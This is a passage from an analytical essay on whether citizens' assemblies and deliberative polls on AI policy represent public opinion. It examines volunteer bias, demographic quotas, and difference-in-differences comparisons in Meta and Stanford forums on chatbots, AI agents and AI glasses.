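The 64 non-graduates have to represent all the non-graduates in the state, including the great majority who ignored the letter. The quota fixes how many there are but doesn't affect which non-graduates volunteered. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post about the algorithm on the blog Equality by Lot, makes the same complaint, saying that quotas "supposedly compensate" for a very unrepresentative pool. Later research has improved other parts of the lottery, but only by making it fairer to the volunteers.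 Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) turned the final step into a simple draw that people can watch, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) makes the choice of panel as random as the organisers' constraints allow.

Quotas on single characteristics can also miss combinations of them. An assembly could have the right number of women and the right number of young people while nearly all the young people were men. Spada and Peixoto divide age, income, education and region into five equal categories each, and gender into two. They calculate that an assembly would need 1,250 members to include just one person from every combination.

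### Why the right ages can bring the wrong opinions

Volunteer bias could remain in the minister's assembly on AI in hiring even if the organisers filled every quota. Suppose they invite 10,000 people, 45% of whom support the hiring rule, and 8% of supporters accept but only 3% of the others do. The pool of volunteers then has 360 supporters and 165 others, so 69% support the rule. If these rates are the same among young and old, men and women, and graduates and non-graduates, the organisers can fill every quota exactly and still seat about 69 supporters in an assembly of 100. The overall acceptance rate is about 5%, close to the median of 4% in the OECD's incomplete records.

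Survey companies face a similar problem and try to correct it with weights, which make the answers of under-represented people count for more. Weights only correct for characteristics the company knows about, and an assembly can hardly use weights because its members expect one vote each.

Demographic quotas would still help if traits such as age and education predicted opinion well. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this for climate change in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and repeatedly selected panels from it with the algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's levels of concern about climate change no better than panels picked at random. Adding quotas for party support made little difference. Only a quota for climate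 concern itself improved the match substantially.

The result is about climate, so views on AI need to be tested separately. The simulation was also an easier task than real recruitment, because it compared each panel with the pool it came from. A real assembly has to match the whole public, most of whom never entered the pool. Demographic quotas can help by restoring groups that seldom volunteer, but the British result gives little reason to assume that the assembly's opinions will then match the public's.

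### Adding a quota for views on AI

Organisers could put one or two questions about AI on the reply form and set quotas for the answers. They might reserve five places out of 40 for people who never use AI, since 13% of people in the Swiss survey had used no AI tool in the past year. Or they might balance people who feel positive, neutral and negative about AI's effect on society. The Swiss organisers had this information about their volunteers, but the report mentions no such target.

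Apart from improving accuracy, checking participants' attitudes could help people feel represented. Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Party allegiance mattered more to them than any demographic characteristic, as did concern about climate change when the assembly was about climate. People who are uneasy about AI may therefore care more about having other uneasy people in an assembly than about having someone their own age.

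One objection to a quota for worry about AI is that it needs a reliable target. Census offices count ages and sexes, but the share of people who are worried about AI has to come from a survey and may change within months. If the Swiss organisers had based the quota on their own survey, which was online-only and had a 10% response rate, the quota would have reproduced any skew in it.

The organisers would also have had to choose which attitude to balance. In the same survey, 63% agreed that AI makes life simpler and 70% wanted strict regulation, so at least 33% of respondents must have agreed with both. A panel that matched the public's general feelings about AI could therefore still be far from the public on regulation. For the hiring rule, the most useful question would be about the rule itself, but campaigners could then work out which answer might help them get selected. Spada and Peixoto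 warn that people can exploit selection criteria they know about, because volunteers with rare combinations of characteristics have better chances. Organisers also cannot verify a volunteer's worry about AI the way they can check her age against a document.

Each extra quota also makes it harder to find enough suitable volunteers. Only 11 of the 177 Swiss volunteers placed themselves on the political right, and it might have been impossible to also require that some of those 11 not use AI. And worried people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more willing to change their minds.

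A loose quota based on answers to one broad question still seems worth having where a good independent survey can supply the target. Asking members about the proposals before the first session and publishing their answers would matter even more, and this can be done without a quota.

### Signs of a skewed group

A reader with only the final report of a mini-public can look for several warning signs.

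- The report leaves out how many people the organisers invited, or makes the response look better than it was. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, the organisers contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 expressed interest but only 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%.
- It compares the members with the volunteers or with survey respondents, and gives no figures for the population.
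- People with little schooling are scarce even after special efforts to recruit them. In the Belgian panel's report, which the consultancy Missions Publiques hosts on its website, the target for people with at most a lower secondary education was 22%. The panel reached about 16%, although half the letters had gone to people in less favourable circumstances.
- The members are unusually active citizens. The Swiss report describes regular voters, most of them in stable financial circumstances, and presents their civic engagement as a strength. It may equally be a sign of who was willing to give up two weekends.
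- The members nearly all agree before they have deliberated. The Belgian panel began with an average of 4.9 out of 5 for the statement that AI has many useful applications. Other Belgians might have scored just as high, but only the same question in a public survey could show it.
- Fewer people vote at the end than came at the start, and the report doesn't describe those who left. Three of the 60 Belgians dropped out, too few to change a near-unanimous vote. In an assembly of 40 split 21 to 19, three departures could reverse the result.

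## Measuring the gap with a comparison group

At Meta's October 2023 forum on AI chatbots, participants and a comparison group of people who didn't deliberate answered the same questions before and after the forum. The published averages show how far apart the two groups were at the start and at the end. Neither the Swiss nor the Belgian organisers reported before-and-after answers from both members and non-members.

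### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What a researcher can calculate | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations set beside an unrelated poll | Nothing exact, because the wording differs | Whether the two groups disagree at all |
| Identical questions to members and the public, once, after the deliberation | The final gap | Whether the members were different from the start |
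| Identical questions to members before and after | The members' change | Whether other people changed too |
| Identical questions before and after, to members and a comparison group | The initial gap, each group's change and the final gap | Whether the comparison group resembles the public |

The third design is tempting because it is cheap. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used it in online discussions about how AI assistants should behave. Before and after some of the sessions, participants said whether the public has useful insights for guiding an assistant's answers to difficult questions. The share who said yes rose in each of these sessions, which the paper calls basic evidence that participants had updated their views. But they had just spent a session offering their own insights, and nobody knows how answers would have changed among people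 who skipped the session.

People's answers can change without any deliberation. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysed 44 questions from the Meta forum. In the comparison group, whose members only filled in two questionnaires, opinions moved closer together on 43 of the 44. Answering a question once can affect how people answer it the next time, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one later, partly because chance affects any single answer. On a measure of this softening that runs up to 1, the participants who deliberated scored 0.564 and the comparison group 0.526. A study without a comparison group could have attributed all of the participants' softening to deliberation.

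### Splitting the final gap in two

Call the participants' average answer P1 before deliberation and P2 after it, and the comparison group's averages at the same times C1 and C2. The initial gap is P1 − C1 and the final gap is P2 − C2. The difference in differences is the participants' change minus the comparison group's change:

(P2 − P1) − (C2 − C1)

Adding the initial gap gives

(P1 − C1) + (P2 − P1) − (C2 − C1) = P2 − C2

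because P1 and C1 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel out. In words, the final gap equals the initial gap plus the difference in differences.

The assembly on AI in hiring ended with 70% support for the rule, while public support was 45%. Suppose members' support had started at 45%, and support in a comparison group that did not attend had risen from 35% to 45% over the same weeks because of news about a faulty recruitment system. Members' support would have risen by 25 points, compared with 10 in the comparison group. The final gap of 25 points would therefore consist of an initial gap of 10 points and a difference in differences of 15.

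The formula works on any four numbers, whatever caused them. To treat the 15 points as the effect of deliberation, the minister has to assume that without the assembly, the members' views would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe how the members' views would have changed without the assembly, so researchers often check whether the two groups moved together in earlier surveys. But, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out, groups that moved together in the past may still diverge later. The Meta forum had only one survey before the event, so this check isn't possible there.

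### The Meta forum of October 2023

Meta ran the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin leads, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* as four independent Deliberative Polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over one weekend, participants discussed policy proposals for chatbots in small video groups, with software managing the queue of speakers. Before and after deliberating, they rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

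The polling firm YouGov recruited people from its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. It interviewed 16,344 people, and 5,476 (34%) expressed interest in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people and assigned the other 1,502 to the comparison group. In total, 1,545 people took part in the forum, and 1,108 in the comparison group completed the second survey.

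The appendix lists all four averages for every proposal, so readers can check that the formula gives the final gap. Three cases show how differently the two parts can combine.

| | Brazil: use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Germany: informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | Germany: rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information |
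|---|---|---|---|
| Participants before (P1) | 5.08 | 3.77 | 5.32 |
| Participants after (P2) | 4.02 | 4.31 | 5.80 |
| Comparison group before (C1) | 5.75 | 4.83 | 6.02 |
| Comparison group after (C2) | 5.85 | 4.76 | 5.49 |
| Initial gap | −0.67 | −1.06 | −0.70 |
| Difference in differences | −1.148 | +0.601 | +1.009 |
| Sum of the two | −1.82 | −0.46 | +0.31 |
| Final gap, directly from P2 − C2 | −1.83 | −0.45 | +0.31 |

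(The last two rows differ slightly because of rounding.)

In Brazil, the participants were already less favourable than the comparison group towards chatbots that use old conversations without telling anyone, and deliberation widened the gap. In Germany, the participants started more than a point below the comparison group on romantic use and ended about half a point below it. On national sources, they started below the comparison group and ended above it.

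The final gap alone would not have shown most of this. A reader who saw only the −0.45 for romantic use in Germany might conclude that deliberation had made participants slightly more cautious, when they had become more permissive.

The split also changes the forecast. A researcher can estimate where the comparison group would have ended up after deliberating by adding the difference in differences to C2. For romantic use in Germany, the estimate is 5.36, slightly in favour, although the participants finished at 4.31, slightly against. For Brazil, it is 4.70, still on the opposing side but closer to the middle than the participants' 4.02.

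### What happened across all the questions

Chang and colleagues compare the groups on 36 items. One of them, on whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, doesn't seem to belong on the 0–10 scale. Participants chose between being told at every response, periodically, at registration or never. Numbering those options from 1 to 4, and "don't know" as 5, reproduces the participants' published averages. The item's averages lie between 2.2 and 2.6 in every country. Read as a score out of 10, the American average of 2.18 would suggest strong opposition to telling users, but only 5.5% of American participants began by saying that a chatbot need not inform users at all.

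The average gaps below leave that item out. They ignore direction, so that gaps above and below zero don't cancel.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before, 35 items | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Average gap after, 35 items | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Significant initial gaps, of 36 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Significant differences in differences, of 36 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

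In Brazil and Spain the participants ended up about twice as far from the comparison group as they had started. In Germany and the United States the average distance hardly changed, although individual gaps grew, shrank or changed sign. Part of every figure is random sampling variation. If answers had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 2.8 points, two random samples of this size would show an average gap of nearly 0.2 even if they came from populations with identical opinions. Spain's initial gap of 0.19 may therefore be due entirely to chance.

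The final gaps were mostly modest, and only four of the 140 were larger than one point, three of them in Brazil. In six cases the two groups' averages finished on opposite sides of the midpoint of 5, though in some of those one group's average was almost exactly 5. A company that used the participants' averages to judge which way the non-deliberators leaned would rarely have been wrong. The exceptions could still matter to it, since one was whether Brazilians would tolerate a chatbot that used their past conversations without telling them.

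### How many of the effects are real

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Chang and colleagues tested the difference in differences for 36 items in each of four countries, for a total of 144 tests. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of these would still be significant. They found 30, including ten that were significant at the stricter 1% level, where one or two would be expected by chance. Deliberation almost certainly changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 results are probably false positives, and we can't tell which from the tests.

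The American results are the least convincing. There were four significant effects, and chance alone would produce about two. If the tests were independent, four or more would turn up about one time in ten without any real effect. One of the four is also for the item about telling users they are talking to a bot, which has an odd scale.

Some outside evidence suggests that the American changes weren't all noise. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the changes among the forum's American participants as a benchmark for how chatbots influence people. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, most of them about a set of policy proposals and the rest about travel. On the forum's questions, those who discussed the proposals tended to change their minds in the same direction as the forum's participants had. If the 2023 changes had been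 only random fluctuations, there would have been no reason to expect that match. Because the changes were so small, though, they are a rough benchmark for any single question.

The deliberations in the four countries were separate, so a result that appears in all four is unlikely to come from an unlucky sample and is more persuasive than a significant effect in any one country. Relative to the comparison group, support for using past conversations without informing users fell in all four countries, significantly in three. Support for using them when users know and can delete their history rose in all four, also significantly in three.

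Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, was less careful in the company's own summary. She wrote that agreement with using past conversations "as long as people are informed" rose as a result of the deliberations (Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). If she meant the proposal without the right to delete, the comparison-group results support her only in Spain. In the United States the participants' average rose by 0.09, and so did the comparison group's. In Brazil the effect was close to zero, and in Germany it was negative. Broxmeyer also reported that a favourable view of AI's impact grew through deliberation. The participants' answers moved that way in all four countries, by between 4 and 9 percentage points, but Chang and colleagues give no comparison-group figures for that question, so the claim rests on the third design and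 shares its weaknesses.

### Why the German results are hard to split

Goyal and colleagues say that the organisers assigned interested people to the two groups at random. If so, the groups should have started out almost alike, with about two significant gaps per country, but Germany had 13. The most likely reason is that the groups didn't stay random. The organisers invited 1,005 interested Germans to the forum and 40% took part, while 81% of the German comparison group answered the second survey. The forum took a weekend, a much bigger commitment than filling in a questionnaire, and it seems to have attracted Germans with somewhat different views, for instance people who were more wary of romantic chatbots. The same could have happened in the other countries, where a much smaller share of the invited people than of the comparison group stayed to the end.

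Chang and colleagues call the German differences substantively small. They were small compared with a 10-point scale, but about as large as the effects of the weekend's deliberation. Ignoring direction, the average initial gap between participants and the comparison group in Germany was 0.37 points, and the average difference in differences, which estimates the effect of deliberation, was 0.31.

Initial gaps can also create false effects. Suppose the German participants' first average on some item was half a point too low by chance. Their second average would probably be closer to the truth, and the rise would look like the result of deliberation. The same error would make the initial gap too negative and the difference in differences too positive. Five of Germany's eight significant effects occurred on items with a significant initial gap, and all five ran in the opposite direction to that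 gap. Chance error in the first survey would produce this pattern, but real persuasion could too. The errors cancel when the initial gap and the difference in differences are added together, so the final gap is safer to use than either one, but they don't cancel in the forecast of 5.36 for romantic use.

Another problem is that the comparison group's answers also changed. On whether people may use AI in their relationships without telling the other person, the German participants' average went from 3.16 to 3.04, while the comparison group's fell from 3.88 to 3.31. Chang and colleagues would attribute the difference in differences, +0.451, to taking part, although the participants' average hardly changed. Perhaps something in the news made Germans more suspicious that month, and deliberation stopped the participants from following. Or the comparison group's first answers may have been unusually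 high. The same doubt applies to national sources, where the comparison group fell by 0.53 points while the participants rose by 0.48. More than half of the largest German effect therefore came from the comparison group, who had read and discussed nothing. If that group had stayed at 6.02, the participants would have finished below it and the gap would not have changed sign.

### The people who were never interested

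The gaps above are between two groups of volunteers, since everyone in the comparison group had told YouGov that they were interested in the forum. If people interested in a weekend about AI tend to hold a particular view of AI, both groups will share that view, and comparing them won't reveal it. Chang and colleagues use the similarity of the groups' first answers to check whether participants' attitudes were representative, and conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. The check can't support that conclusion, because both groups could differ from the public in the same way.

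The organisers weighted each group by age, sex and education, which doesn't correct for interest in AI. About 60% of the participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, which took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release. That was probably well above the share among adults in general. In the United States, the forum's chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. YouGov's panels are also made up of volunteers, and the effect of that self-selection can't be measured even from the full 16,344 interviews.

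Answers from the 10,868 people YouGov interviewed who did not express interest would supply much of the missing comparison. They seem to have been collected in the same baseline survey as the "before" ratings, in which case no new fieldwork is needed. Including them could change the results considerably. In Brazil, 38% of those interviewed were interested, and the comparison group drawn from them rated the use of past conversations without informing users at 5.75. If the other 62% had rated it 4.75, the average for everyone interviewed would have been 5.13. The participants, at 5.08, would then have started very close to the wider sample, and the initial gap of −0.67 would have arisen because the comparison group was unusual.

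*America in One Room*, a 2019 Deliberative Poll of American registered voters, used a wider comparison group. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, the organisers divided a nationally representative sample at random before they knew who was willing to come. The comparison group of 1,101 therefore included people who would have refused. The 526 participants came from the willing members of a group of 2,741. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, uses before-and-after answers from the participants and the comparison group.

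With that design, the initial gap includes volunteer bias, which anyone comparing a mini-public with the public needs to know about. But the difference in differences is less reliable, because volunteers may react to a month's news differently from people who would never attend. Meta's comparison group is better suited to estimating how deliberation affected interested people, but worse at showing how far their views were from everyone else's. A study could do both by surveying interested and uninterested people twice and reporting the two groups' results separately.

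Even a perfect comparison group would only have measured opinion in 2023. By Meta's next forum on generative AI, in October 2024, the subject had changed to AI agents that act on a user's behalf, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

### When "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Outside Germany, Chang and colleagues found few significant initial gaps and took this as evidence that the groups were alike. But a test can miss a real difference when the groups are small or the answers vary widely. In Brazil, an initial gap of −0.57 on humanlike chatbots was significant. The United States had a gap of the same size on AI help in relationships when the other person knows about it, but that gap was not significant because the estimate was less precise.

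*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends a procedure for showing that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, say half a point. She then tests separately whether the data rule out a gap of +0.5 or more and whether they rule out a gap of −0.5 or less. If they rule out both, she can call the groups equivalent within half a point. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so a small or noisy study fails to show equivalence instead of passing by default.

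Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval around the gap lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. For the American groups, with the standard deviation of 2.8 assumed earlier, that interval extends about 0.38 points on either side of the estimate, so only a gap within about 0.12 of zero would pass. Eight of the 35 initial gaps are that small. None of the 35 was statistically significant, so a reader who checked only for significance would have counted all of them as matches.

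The result depends heavily on the margin. Chang and colleagues describe initial differences of up to 0.7 points as minor, and 24 of the 35 would pass with that margin. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can therefore choose their conclusion. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) examines this problem. Organisers of a future forum could avoid it by publishing the margin before the first survey, with a reason tied to the decision at stake. For example, if a company would drop a feature once average support fell below 5, a gap of 0.3 would not matter with support at 8 but could change the decision with support at 5.2.

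*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette, 2023) applies the same reasoning to parallel trends. Failing to find a difference between two groups' earlier trends is weak evidence that the trends matched, so the paper proposes testing whether any difference was negligible. A mini-public's organisers could do this only if they had surveyed both groups at least twice before the first session. Those surveys would also show how much people's answers fluctuate without any deliberation.

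## Reading the other comparisons made on AI

Since the 2023 Meta forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run Deliberative Polls on AI agents, on AI glasses and on a Colorado law about automated decisions. Most had a comparison group, though a smaller one than in 2023. Surveys of people who never deliberated have covered some of the same subjects. The deliberators and the survey respondents mostly agree on the general direction of policy, but there is much less evidence on whether they agree about the details.

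### AI in public services

A Norwegian experiment has one of the clearest designs. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a Deliberative Poll on using AI in three kinds of public decision: refugee reallocation, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. They surveyed both the participants and a comparison group before and after the event. The participants became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions, according to the abstract in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. (CDDRL is the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab.)

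Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental evidence that knowledge raises support for AI, where earlier studies had found only a correlation between the two. The experiment can show that the event as a whole raised support, but not that knowledge was the reason, because people at a Deliberative Poll also talk to each other and question experts, and any of these could have changed their minds.

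Participants in the lab's other events also became more positive about AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the share of participants in ten national samples between 2023 and 2025 who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share rose after deliberation in all ten, by an average of 7.6 percentage points, with rises ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. These results, which include the 2023 figures, are weaker evidence than the Norwegian result because there are no matching figures for the comparison groups. Together, they suggest that people who have just deliberated about AI will usually be somewhat more positive about it than the public is.

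In an October 2025 survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Californians had mixed opinions about whether their government should use AI, and women were less supportive than men. If a Californian assembly ended up clearly in favour, its members might have started with the same mixed opinions. The assembly would probably also have considered particular uses, such as parole, while the survey asked about government use in general, so some of the difference in results would come from the question.

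### AI agents in five countries

In October 2024, Meta and the lab held their forum on AI agents, which users had only begun to explore at the time, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants. Chang and colleagues report that 1,033 people in the comparison group filled in both surveys without deliberating.

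CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises participants' views on 19 proposals. Participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have memory as a default setting or be asked only once. They wanted transparency about the tasks agents complete. They were more willing to let an agent help with a relationship if the other person knew about it.

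CDDRL describes the participants and the comparison group as balanced on demographics and attitudes towards AI. But within any one country, that check could detect only large differences. The forum was five separate deliberations, each with an average of 177 participants and 207 people in the comparison group. Between two random samples of those sizes, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly.

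The match with the population is even less certain. CDDRL claims a match only on gender, although a caption in the same summary calls the participants representative samples of the general population. Large majorities of the participants had already used AI. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it. The participants had therefore gained practical experience as well as new opinions, while most other citizens had no such prompt to try AI.

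Meta concludes that "the public in these regions supports a vision for personalized AI". Like the Belgian organisers' claim, this is about what the public thinks now, and participants' answers after deliberating can't establish that.

Summaries of the forum also differ in how many of the participants' conditions they include. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. CDDRL's summary adds that they wanted users to know when an agent was doing this. A poll without that condition would test a different proposal, and its wording might create a gap between the participants' views and the public's.

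### A law on automated decisions

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the National Deliberation on AI Policies, which covered a subject close to the invented hiring rule. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make or inform decisions about people. They considered AI in the workplace, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that develop or use such systems. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and a comparison group of 273. A separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and a comparison group of 67.

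The design is strong, but the samples are small. If both national groups were random samples of an evenly divided public, their support for a proposal would differ by less than about 9 points in 19 out of 20 cases. For the Colorado groups, the figure is 18 points. The minister's 25-point gap would exceed both figures. A 12-point gap would exceed the national figure, but in Colorado, whose law the participants were discussing, it could be due to chance.

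### AI glasses in the United States and India

In November 2025 Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held two national forums on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The lab's *AI Wearables* announced 550 participants, 300 American and 250 Indian, but the full reports give 319 and 261.

After deliberating, the American participants were more cautious about glasses that act on their own. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average support for glasses that record automatically fell from 3.1 to 2.4, while support for recording only when the wearer says so rose from 7.9 to 8.6. The biggest change was in the share who thought workplaces and schools should make their own rules, which rose from 63% to 80%.

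A comparison group took both surveys, but the American report gives its averages on only two proposals, and only from before the event. Readers can therefore calculate how much participants changed, but not the difference in differences or the final gap between the groups. The significance tests in the report's tables show whether participants changed, not whether they changed more than other people. The fall of 0.76 on glasses that record by themselves is fairly large, but smaller changes are harder to interpret because the German comparison group in 2023 moved by half a point on one question without deliberating.

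The first survey allows a partial check of whether participants' attitudes were representative. The two published proposals are the ones on which the American groups differed significantly. Both would let the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses, one at home and the other at work and school. The comparison group was nearly 0.8 points more favourable on each. Chance would produce roughly two significant gaps among the 27 proposals about glasses, so these gaps may not reflect a real difference. They may also be a sign that people who gave up their time for the forum were warier of autonomous AI.

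As in 2023, the lack of other significant gaps doesn't show that the groups were alike. The gap of 0.79 has a p-value of 0.0225, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. Those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.35, so a gap on that question had to reach about 0.7 points to be statistically significant. The groups would have failed the equivalence test from the 2023 example, with a margin of half a point, even if their averages had been identical, because the 90% confidence interval would extend 0.57 points either way.

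Some of the apparent rise in support came from people who had previously given no opinion. The share of Americans who thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%, while the share answering "don't know" or nothing fell from 11% to 2%. Among those who did give an opinion, support rose only from 66% to 69%, and the change in the average was not significant. An ordinary poll on a new product will also include many people without an opinion, so comparing 68% of deliberators with 59% of poll respondents would make the two groups look further apart than they are.

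The choice of question matters just as much. After deliberating, 68% of American participants wanted people to decide for themselves about using AI glasses in public, while 65% opposed having no rules. At least 32% must have held both opinions. Perhaps they wanted a few basic rules and personal judgement for everything else. A newspaper could truthfully report either that Americans want freedom to use AI glasses or that they oppose having no rules. Whichever story it chose, a poll with only the matching question would seem to confirm that story.

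In an imagined future where AI glasses were common, 72% of Indian participants wanted governments to decide how people could use them in public, compared with 37% of Americans. In its separate report on India, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found no significant differences in attitude between participants and the comparison group at the start, although the comparison group had less education.

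Even so, Indian and American participants may not mean the same thing when they answer "agree". After deliberating, 71% of Indian participants wanted governments to decide how people may use the glasses at work and in school, and 37% wanted no rules there, so at least 7% wanted both. Before deliberating, at least 12% did. One explanation is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Acquiescence might also partly explain the more worrying finding that just over half of the Indian participants, compared with 20% of the Americans, agreed that the online platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

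It's also unclear how well informed these considered opinions were. After a forum about AI wearables, only 33% of Indian participants picked the right description of them, about the same as before. In the United States the share rose from 46% to 60%. Participants in both countries learned what "frontier AI" meant, but few could say what kind of data language models use. They may not have needed to know that to judge whether strangers should be able to film them with AI wearables.

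### A forum backed by six companies

The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents also took place in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft backed it, and organisations including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* both call the participants a representative sample, but neither mentions a comparison group.

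The participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that agents ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them from location or language.

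The finding about approval is the most useful one for the companies and the hardest to generalise. A payment company needs to know how many customers would let an agent move money if they had to confirm each transfer. People who have spent hours discussing safeguards may trust a confirmation button more than customers who see it for the first time, or they may trust it less because they have thought about how often people click without reading. To find out, the organisers could ask people who hadn't taken part about the same proposal, including the safeguard.

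### How quickly the results age

In 2023, before they deliberated, 49.8% of the American participants in the Meta forum saw a positive impact from AI on their lives. In 2025 only 38.2% of the American participants in the wearables forum did, and deliberation raised the share to 47.2%. People who had just deliberated in 2025 were therefore slightly less positive than the 2023 participants had been before they began. (The Stanford report says that the share after deliberation fell by 9.7 points between the two forums, but its own figures, 54.4% and 47.2%, give a fall of 7.2.)

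The starting figure was 11.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a larger difference than the effect of either event (4.6 points in 2023 and 9.0 in 2025). The two events had different participants, and the later one may have attracted more sceptics, so some of the drop may not reflect a change in American opinion. But the 2023 results and the 2024 answers about agents may no longer match what an informed public thinks.

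### A survey that presents the arguments first

A survey can take people part of the way to a considered opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland questioned 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, which begins with background on what AI can do and what has gone wrong. It then describes a proposal that AI systems must pass tests, run by the government or an approved independent body, before anyone can use them for decisions with a significant impact on people. One example is software that companies use to decide whom to hire.

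Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each one was. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. Many people must therefore have seen merit on both sides. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

Just before that final question, respondents rated how acceptable the proposal was, from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 ("just tolerable") to 10 (very acceptable). Of all respondents, 85% gave it at least a 5. The minister could use the same scale for her hiring rule, because it measures acceptance separately from support. Here, about 6 in 100 people could at least tolerate a proposal they did not favour. The survey didn't test whether they would feel differently if a citizens' assembly had written the proposal.

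The result is encouraging for assemblies that have called for independent checks on AI, as the Swiss one did in 2025. Unlike respondents to an ordinary poll, the people surveyed had heard arguments on both sides. But they didn't discuss the arguments with anyone, and they weren't asked their opinion of the proposal before the briefing, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed their minds. A supporting argument always came first, and several supporting arguments described people who had been harmed, such as benefit claimants wrongly accused of fraud, while most of the opposing ones were general points about costs, innovation and bureaucracy.

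Recruitment could also have affected the figure. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%. Support ranged from 75% among people with no more than a high-school education to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. An assembly with too few less educated members could therefore start out more supportive than the public. Its majority view would still have matched the public's, as would that of almost any group of Americans.

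### What people choose when they can't have everything

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey made people choose between safety, innovation and international cooperation, which few people object to when asked about them one at a time. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

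Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing and in war. They then saw three pairs of proposals for regulating AI in each of these areas. Each proposal had one of two aims (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), one of two authors (government authorities or technology firms) and one of two levels (national or international). Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both.

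Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that aimed at innovation, which means that respondents chose them about 56% of the time and the others about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in around 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents could not choose on that basis. In those pairs, exactly half of the proposals with a given aim win. If *x* is the share of choices that went to safety when the aims differed, then

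0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56

and *x* is about 0.61. The same calculation gives government authorities about 53% of choices against technology firms, and international rules about 53% against national ones.

An assembly that votes almost unanimously to put safety first would thus share these publics' preference but greatly overstate their agreement, since about four in ten choices favoured innovation when it conflicted with safety. The seven countries also differed. Chinese respondents showed no statistically significant preference for safety, and they preferred national rules to international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by governments. Even a well-run assembly of Germans couldn't represent Brazilians' views on that question.

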